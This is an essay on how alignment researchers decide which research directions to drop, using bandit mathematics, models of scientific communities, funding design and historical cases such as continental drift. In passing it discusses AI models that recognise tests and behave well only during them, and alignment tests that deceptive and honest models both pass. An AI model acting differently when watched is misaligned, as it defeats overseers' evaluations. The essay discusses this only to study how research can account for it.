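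Even a small error rate is enough to spoil the benefit of easy trials. If trials wrongly approve 5% of the directions that don't work, a group that tries all 100 will get 4 real successes and 4.8 false ones. Screening by intuition first would leave 2.8 real successes and 1.4 false ones. The group would lose some good directions, but about two-thirds of its apparent successes would be real instead of fewer than half. A quick screen may therefore be worth keeping even when trials take almost no effort, provided that intuition has some accuracy on the questions that trials cannot settle.

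Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-generated research to be especially hard to find, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Repeating a study may not help, because ten papers that each suggest a model is safe can all be wrong if they share one false assumption about how models behave.

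Other fields often recover from such mistakes because later work exposes them. OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment cannot count on such correction, since people may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw in the work used to judge it safe.

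Chen and colleagues accept that automation can be dangerous where people judge results badly, and say they chose to work on failures with public benchmarks for that reason. They also tested their best methods on a benchmark the agents never saw and in open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. This is a reasonable answer for sycophancy or jailbreaks in today's models, but it doesn't extend to a method meant for systems that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

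Some researchers hope that progress on measurable problems will carry over to those that are hard to measure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents take on problems with no automatic score. Bowkis and colleagues argue that to confirm that training on a measurable task has carried over to a hard-to-measure one, someone must be able to evaluate the hard-to-measure task. They suggest testing agents on completed research that the agents have not seen, where the answer is known, and on problems that experts can judge but non-experts cannot.

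They also list choosing research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly. Whether a group hands this choice to agents or leaves it to its senior researchers, it can measure the hit rate only on directions whose outcomes it can check. For the others, it would not know whether its intuition was passing 70% of the good ideas or 30%.

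## Giving up too early: what bandit problems show

The arithmetic so far has covered only directions that each get one full trial. Often a direction gets several smaller attempts, and after each one the group decides whether to make another. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Playing a machine to learn its chances is called exploring, and playing the one that looks best so far is called exploiting.

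### Dropping the better option

Imagine a researcher with an established method, which succeeds half the time, and a new one. The new method really succeeds 70% of the time, but the researcher doesn't know this and begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives an estimated success rate of

(s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

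The estimate starts at one half and falls below it only when failures outnumber successes. A researcher who always uses the method that looks better, and favours the new one in a tie, will drop the new method as soon as that happens. They will never come back to it, because only further tries could raise the estimate.

Let x be the chance that failures ever take the lead. The first try fails 30% of the time, and that is enough. If it succeeds, failures have to gain two steps instead of one, and they gain each step with chance x. So

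x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 3/7. A value of 1 would mean failures always take the lead and then extend it without limit, which can't happen to a method that succeeds 70% of the time. The probability that the researcher gives up is therefore 3/7, or about 43%. In seven out of ten cases where the researcher gives up, it happens after the first try.

A more patient researcher might wait until failures outnumber successes by three before dropping the method. The chance that failures ever extend their lead by one is 3/7, whatever the current lead, so this researcher drops the method with probability (3/7)³, or about 8%.

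| The researcher drops the new method when failures lead by | Chance of losing it |
|---|---|
| 0 (fast dismissal, with no tries) | 100% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 8% |

Fast dismissal is the extreme case of giving up too early. A researcher who does this never tries a new method if it looks even slightly worse than the established one at the start, however good it is.

Waiting longer before giving up loses successes when the new method is worse. If its true success rate is only 30%, failures take an average of 2.5 tries to lead by one and 7.5 tries to lead by three. Each try yields an average of 0.2 fewer successes than the established method, so waiting for the larger lead loses one more success. With the 70% method, waiting gains about 7 successes over 100 tries. If every new method is one of these two kinds, waiting is better over 100 tries when at least one in eight is good, and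 over 1,000 tries when at least one in 70 is. If only 4% were good, as in the earlier worked example, waiting would be better over 1,000 tries but not over 100.

The danger doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied people who choose one after another between two options of unknown worth and see all earlier results. If everyone takes the option with the better average so far, the chance that nearly all of them end up with the worse one is at least proportional to the gap between the two. Pessimism about uncertain options gives a similar result. An exercise in Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to prove that the better option can be abandoned for good in this way even if each option is first tried a fixed number of times.

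People can also stop learning while they are still working. In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi describe a seller who doesn't know which of two demand curves is correct and always charges the price that looks most profitable. The seller can settle on a price at which both curves predict the same sales, and then more sales won't help the seller learn which curve is correct. Similarly, researchers can't use an alignment test to distinguish honest models from deceptive ones if both pass it.

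The slot machine's chance of paying out doesn't improve with play, but researchers get better at using a method with practice. Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997) give a similar warning in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms* about applying their model to workers, who may improve at a job by doing it. An early failure in research is therefore weaker evidence against a method than the formula assumes, which is a reason to wait a little longer before giving up.

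### The Gittins index

John Gittins worked out how long the researcher should wait, first with D. M. Jones in 1974 and then alone in 1979. They assumed that each success is worth β times as much as one a try earlier, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. This has the same effect as a chance of 1 − β that the work ends after each try, so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to ten tries on average.

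Gittins gave each option an index:

G = the highest possible value, over all rules for when to stop, of (expected discounted successes before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted tries before stopping)

The best policy is always to use the option with the highest index. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, explains an option's index as the success rate at which a rival option, whose rate is known, would be an equally good choice to use next. The index of an uncertain option is higher than its estimated success rate because the researcher can continue if the results are good and stop if they are bad.

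Before the Gittins index, the problem had seemed hopeless because one had to consider the records of all the options together. Ten options with 100 possible records each give 100¹⁰ combinations. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) explains that the index splits this into a separate problem for each option, which in this example means about 1,000 index values.

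In Weber's table for a discount factor of 0.9, an untested option has an index of 0.7029. (The table counts one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for every option, so an untested option is listed under 1 and 1.) One failure lowers the index to 0.5001. That is just above the 0.5 of an established method that succeeds half the time, so the new method deserves another try. A second failure lowers its index to 0.3796, and the researcher should then drop it.

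The index can also be higher for an option with a worse record. A drug with one success and two failures has an estimated success rate of 40%, and one with five successes and six failures has 46%. Their indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so a doctor following the rule would use the less tested drug next.

In the researcher's case, the rule is to drop the new method once failures outnumber successes by two. This rule abandons the 70% method 18% of the time, even though no other policy does better on average under these assumptions. The economist Michael Rothschild similarly showed in 1974 that a seller who experiments optimally with prices may never learn which is best. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2023) describes it as well known that whenever future rewards are discounted, the best policy has some chance of settling on a worse option. So a group that loses a good idea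 has not necessarily judged badly.

### Upper confidence bounds

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proposed a rule in 2002 that needs no prior and no discounting. The researcher tries every option once, and from then on uses the option with the highest value of

average result so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the total number of tries so far and n is the number given to this option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The sum is an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how good the option could be in view of its record. If the option is as good as that, using it pays off, and if it isn't, the new result lowers the estimate.

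Suppose that of 20 tries, 17 went to an established method, which succeeded 9 times, and 3 went to a new one, which succeeded once. Their averages are 0.53 and 0.33, but their bonuses are 0.59 and 1.41. The totals are 1.12 and 1.75, so the new method gets the next try.

A neglected option's bonus keeps growing, though more and more slowly, because t rises while n stays the same, so every option eventually gets another try. The total loss compared with always using the best option grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. Always taking what looks best can get stuck on a worse option, so its loss grows in proportion to the number of tries. Banihashem and colleagues show that a fixed amount of optimism doesn't entirely prevent this, so the bonus has to keep growing. They also find that when people learn from one another's results, having a small share of optimists among them helps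 a great deal.

### More options than anyone can try

Trying every option even once is too much for alignment research, where a model can write thousands of proposals. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with more options than the square root of the number of tries, such as more than 20 options for 400 tries. In these problems, the standard upper-confidence rule spends too many tries on poor options. It does much better when limited to a random subset of the options, about 20 in this example.

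In their simulations, an even simpler rule did better still. It tried each option in a random subset once, then always used the one with the best average so far. Choosing this way often loses the 70% method, but when many options are close to the best, losing one hardly matters because another soon takes its place.

Berry and colleagues considered an unlimited supply of untried options whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They call dropping each option at its first failure and never returning to it an excellent strategy. It works even better if you settle on any option that succeeds many times in a row, or on the best one so far if none does. Over 500 tries, their strategies succeed up to 92% of the time. A strategy that waits for longer and longer runs of failures before dropping an option succeeds only 79% of the time, because it spends too many tries on mediocre options.

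Berry and colleagues' result is the best mathematical case for rejecting ideas quickly. When good options are plentiful, a group with no skill at judging them can ignore most of them at random and lose little. But in their model, one option in ten succeeds more than 90% of the time, and they warn that the best strategies are different when even the best options sometimes fail. If only one research direction in 25 would work, a group that drops a good one after an unlucky pilot has to try another 25 on average to find a replacement. The result therefore applies better to variations on a probe than to approaches for controlling superhuman systems, where good options may be very rare.

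### How much time is left

Exploring helps only if there is time to use what one learns. With one try left, a researcher should take the option that looks better, so an untested method with a uniform prior over its success rate is worth choosing only if the known alternative succeeds less than half the time.

With two tries left, the researcher can learn something from the first. The untested method succeeds on that try with probability 1/2. If it does, its estimated rate rises to 2/3 and the researcher uses it again. If it fails, the researcher switches to the known method, whose success rate is r. The expected number of successes is

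1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × r) = 5/6 + r/2

Using the known method twice gives 2r. The untested method is better when r is below 5/9, or about 0.56. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) derives a general formula in a two-period version of Rothschild's pricing problem, and the formula gives the same threshold for a uniform prior.

The threshold rises with the number of tries. The value for a discount factor of 0.75 comes from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reprinted in *Gittens Index* (2019), and the value for 0.9 comes from Weber's table.

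| Tries left | Try an untested method if the known one succeeds less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 on average (discount factor 0.75) | 62% |
| 10 on average (discount factor 0.9) | 70% |

Giving up sooner is also right when the horizon is short. At a discount factor of 0.75, one failure lowers the new method's index to 0.4256, below the established method's 0.5. The best policy is then to drop the new method immediately, even though this policy has a 43% chance of abandoning a method that succeeds 70% of the time.

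Some forecasts imply that alignment researchers have very little time. In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly an AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

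If a method has to be ready by the end of 2027, a group starting in December 2026 has time for three four-month projects, one after another. With only three tries, the group should test a new idea only if it looks nearly as good as the existing method, and should drop it after the first failure. Someone who expects this deadline therefore has a good reason to dismiss more directions.

But the model depends on the number of tries, not the number of months. In a year, AI agents can do about 180 two-day runs one after another, and far more in parallel. Faster AI progress may therefore allow more tries at methods that agents can test, even though it leaves fewer months, while for a new theory of agency it mostly just reduces the time available.

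The forecasts also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, made only a slight change in August. Less than three months later, the project shortened its forecasts sharply, mainly because of the evaluation group METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic.

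Because the horizon is so uncertain, planning for its most likely value can be a mistake. Suppose the known method succeeds 60% of the time, and a researcher tries a new one once and keeps it only if it succeeds. The new method has a 50% chance of succeeding on that first try, so trying it loses 0.1 expected successes. If it succeeds, its estimated success rate rises to 2/3, which adds about 0.067 expected successes on every later try. With two tries in all, the expected gain is 0.03, which is less than the loss. With twenty tries, it is 0.63. The experiment is therefore worth making if the chance of having twenty tries instead of two is at least one in nine.

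This calculation gives every success the same value. A researcher who thinks alignment work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon should give more weight to the short horizon. But a pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues call for, would leave time for more tries.

### When only the best result counts

The bandit model measures a strategy by its total successes across all tries. This suits a doctor choosing treatments, because each patient matters, but it may not suit alignment research. If the aim is to have one working method by the time dangerous systems arrive, ten failed approaches do little harm beyond the time they took.

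The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this kind of search in 1979. Pandora has a number of boxes, each with a prize of unknown value. She pays to open a box, may stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found. Without discounting, the index g of a box is the value at which

cost of opening = expected amount by which the prize exceeds g

She should open boxes from highest index to lowest, and stop once she has a prize worth more than the index of every unopened box.

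Suppose a safe direction will certainly produce a method worth 60, while a long shot has a 10% chance of producing one worth 100 and otherwise produces nothing. Each takes 1 unit of effort to try. The safe direction's index is 59. The long shot's index is 90, because 0.1 × (100 − 90) = 1. The group should therefore try the long shot first, even though its average result is only 10. If it fails, the group can still try the safe direction. This order is worth 62.1 on average, compared with 59 for the safe direction alone.

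If the group instead had only one try, choosing the long shot would give up an average of 50. Trying the long shot first makes sense only if the group loses little when it fails and can still go back to something safer.

Not all alignment work is like this. People use AI models now, so methods that make those models safer have value every month. Several partial methods together may also protect better than the best one alone. And Pandora can see exactly what each prize is worth, whereas researchers who try many methods may pick one that tested well only by luck.

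When the best result matters most, researchers will probably explore too little unless someone encourages them to. James March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that exploiting what an organisation already knows brings surer and quicker returns than exploring. Organisations that learn from their results therefore tend to drift towards exploitation, which works in the short run but can ruin them in the long run. A researcher who needs a paper within the year is under similar pressure to exploit, even if the field would gain more from a long shot.

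### Options that change while nobody tries them

In the problem that Gittins solved, an option stays the same until someone tries it again. Weber points out that, as a result, a researcher who rightly leaves an uncertain option for one with a known success rate never has a reason to return. Permanent dismissal therefore makes sense in that model.

Better models and new tools can make a failed research direction workable, as has happened with several alignment methods, and AI agents can make it easier to test. In *Restless Bandits* (1988), Peter Whittle studied problems like this, where options can change whether or not anyone uses them. He proposed an index for each option, equal to the payment for leaving it alone that would make using it and leaving it equally good. Unlike the Gittins index, this rule isn't always optimal, and some problems have no such index.

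For a dismissed direction, a simpler calculation gives a rough review date. Suppose a direction has a 2% chance of working now, and that in each later year there is a 10% chance that some advance makes it workable if it wasn't already. After t years, the chance that it works is

1 − 0.98 × 0.9ᵗ

The chance of success is about 12% after one year and 21% after two. If a trial takes 10 researcher-months and success would be worth 50 researcher-months, the direction is worth trying once its chance of success passes 20%. The group is right to reject it today but should look again in two years. If AI agents halve the researcher time a trial takes, the threshold falls to 10%, and the direction passes it within a year.

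Nobody knows these rates for real directions, so a condition for revisiting a rejected direction is often more useful than a date. The critic's reason for rejecting it usually suggests one. A researcher who rejects debate because current models argue too badly could name a test of argument and reconsider debate when a model passes it. An objection that a method needs too many labelled examples no longer applies once labels become cheap. If the objection is that the method will fail on systems more capable than their overseers, better tools may never remove it, but the critic can still say what evidence would change their mind.

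A condition for reopening a rejected direction requires no review until it is met, but someone has to watch for it, and it covers only the changes that the critic foresaw. Setting a review date adds a few minutes' reading, but gives reviewers a chance to notice other changes. Because AI models change so quickly, a group could reread its list of rejected directions whenever a much stronger model comes out, and run new pilots on the few whose original objection no longer holds.

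## What happens when everyone rejects the same ideas

An idea that one group wrongly rejects can still be tested if another group judges it differently. This happens less often when the groups make the same mistakes.

Suppose five groups consider a good idea, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their errors are independent, all five reject it only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If they always judge alike, all five reject it 30% of the time, as often as a single group would. Judgements are correlated when they tend to be wrong about the same cases.

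Even a little correlation matters. Suppose that 10% of the time something makes all five groups judge alike, such as a famous critic's essay, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The chance that all five reject the idea is then

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 3.2%

which is 13 times as high as with independent errors. Having twenty groups instead of five would only reduce it to 3%, because the essay would reach all twenty.

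Pooling judgements also helps when they are independent. In the earlier example with 100 directions, the group found about 1.8 working ones by following one researcher's intuition. If five equally accurate researchers judged independently and the group followed the majority, 19 directions would pass, few enough for the group to try them all, and about 3.3 of them would work. If the five always agreed, they would do five times as much reading as one researcher, and the group would still find about 1.8.

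### Dividing the work

A field can also lose by agreeing even when everyone is right about which direction is best. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. They all use the method they agree is more likely to succeed, but only the other one could have worked, so they never find the structure.

Suppose 100 researchers can each work on one of two directions. With n people, the favoured direction succeeds with probability 0.5(1 − e^(−n/20)) and the unfavoured one with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−n/20)). Each extra person helps less than the one before, and the chances stay below 50% and 20% respectively, however many people are added. The results below assume that the two directions succeed or fail independently.

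| People on the favoured direction | People on the unfavoured direction | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 53% |
| 80 | 20 | 56% |
| 64 | 36 | 57% |
| 50 | 50 | 56% |

The first person to leave the favoured direction lowers its chance of success by about 0.02 percentage points, because 99 others are still working on it. That person adds about 0.5 points to the total by starting on the other direction. The best split is 64 to 36, but moving just 20 people brings most of the gain, so the field can benefit without precise estimates.

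The gain depends on the unfavoured direction having a reasonable chance. If its ceiling were 2% instead of 20%, the best split would still put about 11 people on it, but they would raise the total by only 0.2 points. They could probably do more good on a third direction.

The benefit of splitting the group also depends on why the directions fail. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, which makes the chance of success under an 80–20 split 62% instead of 56%. If the second direction could work only when the first would too, splitting the group could never raise that chance above 50%. Two interpretability methods that both need a network to store concepts in a simple linear form may fail together, so a field gains less from pursuing both than from pursuing directions that rest on different assumptions.

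Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. Suppose the unfavoured direction needs 40 people to reach its full 20% chance of success. By his formula, one person would have a chance of about 0.04%, and 20 people would have a 10% chance. No one gains by switching to it alone, even though the field would benefit if 40 people switched together. He suggests that laboratory heads can solve this because their students move with them. For the same reason, a funder that wants to give a neglected direction a fair trial may have to pay for a team.

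### Credit as a reason to spread out

Researchers can divide the work well even if they are selfish. Kitcher assumed that they want only to win a prize, and that everyone working on a successful direction is equally likely to win it. A researcher's chance of winning is then the chance that their direction works, divided by the number of people working on it.

In the example with 100 researchers, each has about a 0.5% chance of the prize if they all work on the favoured direction. The first to switch to the other direction would have about a 1% chance. Researchers keep switching until nobody would gain by it, which leaves 79 on the favoured direction and 21 on the other. This split gives the field a 56% chance of success, just below the best possible 57%, though nobody was trying to help the field.

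Michael Strevens makes a related argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He says the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first allocates effort efficiently when a second success adds little to the first. For example, once someone has found a molecule's structure, finding it again by another method is worth much less.

Alignment research only partly fits this description. Several imperfect safety methods may protect better than one, so a second success can be worth a lot. The incentive also works only if people can recognise success. A researcher who thinks an unpopular approach would have a 20% chance of working for superhuman systems can't expect credit soon, because it may take years to find out whether it worked. Meanwhile, researchers on popular directions can publish improvements on today's models. Credit is probably better at spreading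 people across measurable problems than at drawing them to ones that are hard to measure.

### When everyone sees the same bad result

Researchers who start with different opinions can still all reject an idea because they share evidence. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try the new treatment, which is in fact better, and the other two keep using the old one. Each trial of the new treatment has a 40% chance of giving a result that counts mildly against it, so there is a 16% chance that both trials do.

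If all four see both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again, and further use of the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The ring found the better option more often but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of up to six researchers, and those with fewer connections again tended to be slower and more reliable. In these sparser networks, a bad run of results misled only a few people at a time, so others continued to test the better option.

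The long neglect of the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers motivated a 2010 version of the model. In it, he found that stubborn researchers could protect an idea in the same way. But disagreement helped only if it eventually ended, and a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree after 10,000 rounds of experiments.

The benefit of limiting communication depends on the simulation's settings, so it doesn't follow that alignment researchers should talk less. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had compared options that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage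 was also smaller in larger groups and when each researcher collected more data per round.

Even with Zollman's tiny difference in success rates, 100 fully connected researchers found the better option 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. When the 100 researchers were connected in a ring, they always found it but needed an average of 1,977 rounds. A field with a deadline would rarely accept a hundredfold delay to avoid a risk of about 1% of missing the better option.

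Rosenstock and colleagues still found that less communication helps when a few people collect small amounts of data on options that are hard to tell apart. That may well describe some neglected alignment directions, where three or four people have a handful of ambiguous results. But researchers also need one another's data most in these cases. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend keeping all the data available and having some people continue to test the option that looks worse, or requiring more evidence before anyone draws a conclusion. In alignment, a group could publish every failed pilot but agree not to drop a direction until, say, two teams had tried it separately.

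### Following colleagues

People can also give up an idea without being persuaded that it is bad. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, changed this kind of model so that researchers get a benefit from doing what their neighbours do. Each researcher chooses the option with the higher value of

k × (neighbours who chose it − neighbours who chose the other) + expected success rate

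where k measures how much they care about fitting in. Take a researcher who thinks a new method succeeds 60% of the time and the usual one 50%, has four colleagues who all use the usual one, and has a k of 0.02. The new method scores 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 and the usual one 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.58. The researcher therefore uses the method they think is worse, and nobody gets new data about the better one.

Weatherall and O'Connor find that conformity generally makes a community less likely to reach an accurate consensus. They also describe an earlier model in which conformity often helps, because each person starts with a private piece of evidence that is more likely to be right than wrong, and following the majority pools that evidence. By the same reasoning, newcomers to alignment can trust the field's opinion of linear probes more safely than its opinion of methods for superhuman systems, which many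 people may have copied from someone else.

### Copying what looks successful

A more ambitious simulation lets the simulated scientists build their own theories. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of communities with 20 to 200 artificial scientists. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network, trained to predict data the scientist had collected from an invented world. Scientists could copy parts of one another's theories. They judged a theory by how well it fitted the data already collected, but Louis and Dubova could also measure how well it described the whole world.

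Theories looked better than they were even when nobody copied anyone, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. The gap was also larger in communities where scientists strongly preferred to copy whatever looked most successful. Such copying had almost no effect on the average theory's true quality (correlation −0.05), but it improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and made the best quarter worse (−0.57).

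Loss of variety is a likely reason. In the quarter of communities that most favoured apparent success, predictions by scientists studying the same part of the world differed only about a quarter as much as in the communities that favoured it least. The communities that most favoured apparent success abandoned poor theories quickly but had fewer alternatives to develop into a better one. Louis and Dubova also ran a computer search for the habits that would make a community's theories look as good as possible. The search produced strong copying and the most complex theories allowed, and the theories' true performance got worse.

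Whether this trade-off is bad depends on what the field needs. A company that wants reasonable safeguards on every model it releases gains when weak teams copy strong ones. But copying lowers the quality of the best theory, which matters most if the aim is to find one method that works on much more capable systems. The simulated scientists were also much simpler than real ones, who can notice that a popular theory has been tested only on easy cases.

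Researchers can learn from each other's successes and still preserve some variety in their approaches. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always switched to the best one available. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different ways of improving teamwork succeed because they keep several solutions under consideration until the group has to agree. An alignment team could therefore learn from a rival's success by borrowing one component and testing it within its own approach.

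### How correlated judgement is in alignment

The best direct evidence suggests that safety researchers' quick preferences are closer to independent than one might expect. The ten researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues agreed 53% of the time before discussion. If two people share a judgement some of the time and otherwise each toss a coin, 53% agreement means they share a judgement only 6% of the time. All ten came from two organisations, MATS and Constellation, so this is some evidence that shared training doesn't make people judge alike.

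But when researchers held judgements with strong confidence after discussion, agreement reached 68%, for which the same calculation gives 36%. Confident judgements are the most likely to settle a decision. Some of this agreement must come from noticing real flaws, as reviewers should. Comparing similar proposals also can't show whether everyone is dismissing a whole approach.

Arb Research lists about 70 agendas, so the field has not settled on a single idea. Prominent researchers also disagree sharply. Soares and Christiano drew different conclusions about which work is worth doing, so people who defer to one will reject different things from people who defer to the other. This disagreement protects ideas that at least one camp likes, but not ideas that both reject.

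Shared training may narrow the field even if trainees think for themselves. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, some doing safe research that succeeded 80% of the time and others doing risky research that succeeded less often but brought more credit. Old laboratories closed, and students from the most successful laboratories opened new ones with the same approach. Risky research could do well because a laboratory with a big success produced many successors, but it lost ground when students could not repeat their adviser's success.

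A mentor can teach someone to train and test a probe in a few months, but teaching someone to find a new way of defining agency is much harder. If O'Connor is right, mentors with teachable methods will train more of the next generation's mentors, and reviewers will increasingly come from their areas, even if nobody dismisses the other approaches. Her model contains no data on alignment, though, and programmes could prevent this by choosing their mentors deliberately.

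Funding can make decisions about research correlated even when researchers' opinions are not. A small number of philanthropic funders and AI companies pay for much of alignment research. If a hundred researchers disagree about an idea but one grant-maker decides whether to fund it, the idea has one chance of being funded. The number of independent decisions matters more than the number of funders or their budgets. Having five funders helps only if they reach their own conclusions, and they may instead ask the same advisers or treat another funder's refusal as a warning.

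### AI agents that think alike

AI systems could make researchers' judgments even more correlated, because thousands of researchers may ask the same few models what to try. The copies of Claude that chose their own directions in April 2026 soon converged on a few approaches. Assigning different starting points helped them but did not help the stronger agents in the August study, so the problem may be shrinking. However, neither study tested agents on a question without a score. If every group screened ideas with the same model, the groups would also share its biases, such as the preference for obvious pilots that Kanke found.

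In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that developers should build teams of AI agents that approach problems differently, instead of relying on one very capable model. They expect such a team to search more widely and to avoid settling on an early answer. Different agents could also handle careful checking and bold guessing, since one agent may find it hard to do both well. They base their argument on the history of science and on models of human groups, and they think the same mathematics applies to AI.

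They may be right, but only if the agents differ in ways that affect their mistakes. Telling ten copies of a model to act as a sceptic, an optimist and so on changes what they write, but all ten may still share any blind spot from training. Researchers could check for this by having the agents judge old proposals with known outcomes and counting how often they are wrong about the same ones. If models from different developers share fewer errors than copies of one model, using several of them as reviewers would be an easy improvement.

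### Lotteries and single-reviewer approval

Leaving some funding decisions to chance keeps a shared taste from deciding everything. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the proposals that are clearly flawed, fund the few that are clearly excellent, and draw lots among the rest. Without a lottery, someone whose proposal always ranks just below the cutoff would be rejected every time they applied to the same reviewers. If the draw funds one in five proposals, they have a 67% chance of a grant within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵).

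A lottery discards whatever the reviewers know about the proposals in the draw. In the example with 100 directions, a lottery among all of them would find fewer than half as many working ones as ordinary intuition would. A lottery among only the middle-ranked proposals loses much less information. When safety researchers were unsure, they agreed at close to chance level, which suggests that their ranking of middling proposals contains little information. A funder that thinks the ranking is somewhat informative can give higher-ranked proposals more tickets.

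A funder can let one reviewer approve a grant over the others' objections. Suppose five reviewers judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of liking an ordinary good idea but only a 20% chance of liking a strange good one. Under a majority vote, the ordinary idea has an 84% chance of approval and the strange one has a 6% chance. If one reviewer's approval is enough, the strange idea's chance rises to 67%.

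The drawback is that a bad idea with a 30% chance of pleasing each reviewer would get through 83% of the time. The funder therefore has to limit these approvals, for instance to one per reviewer each year, so that reviewers save them for ideas they feel strongly about. The funder also has to choose reviewers with different tastes, because if all five share the same taste, the strange idea has a 20% chance under either rule.

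There is some evidence that unusual proposals lose out in group decisions. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, novel proposals faced a penalty only after the review panels met. Letting a reviewer commit to a proposal before the meeting would protect it during the group decision. Reviewers could still meet to correct misreadings, as long as they wrote down their own scores first.

If mentors and colleagues have already convinced researchers that a direction is hopeless, nobody will submit a proposal for it, so neither a lottery nor an enthusiastic reviewer can help. A funder could ask for such proposals by setting aside money for small teams to work on a few directions that its own reviewers rank near the bottom. Most of these projects would probably fail, but the funder could use the successes to make its first estimate of how often its reviewers reject something good.

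## Scientific ideas dismissed early: those that worked and those that did not

Alignment is a young field, and most of the directions its researchers dismissed were never tested. In older sciences, researchers have had decades to learn whether some dismissed ideas worked. Scientists rejected a few of these ideas on a quick impression and others only after years of argument or experiment, so the cases support different conclusions about fast dismissal.

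### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. This explained why their coastlines fit together and why similar fossils and rocks are found on opposite sides of an ocean. Many geologists rejected the idea in the 1920s, especially in the United States. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes a 1926 symposium in New York where many speakers were sarcastic to the point of insult. In 1928 the Chicago geologist Rollin Chamberlin quoted a colleague as saying that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years", as The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) recounts.

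The rejection of continental drift was hostile but not fast. *American Intransigence* (2007) points out that Americans had discussed the idea extensively before the symposium, and disputes the usual view that the meeting turned them against it.

Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the common explanation that geologists dismissed drift because Wegener had no mechanism for it. The forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were unconvincing, and Discover's *Continental Drift* calls many of the criticisms valid. But the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat makes the rock beneath the crust circulate slowly and carry the continents along. American opposition continued even though many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, and today's geologists broadly agree with him.

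Oreskes attributes American geologists' opposition to continental drift to three earlier commitments. They believed in weighing several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have picked his theory first and then looked for support. They also interpreted the past by assuming that it worked like the present, for example by treating certain fossils as signs of a tropical climate, and drifting continents made such inferences unsafe. They also had a model of how mountains float on denser rock, in which the crust varies in density but not in thickness. It predicted gravity measurements across the United States very accurately. Moving continents would have squeezed the crust into different thicknesses, so the geologists kept their model and rejected drift.

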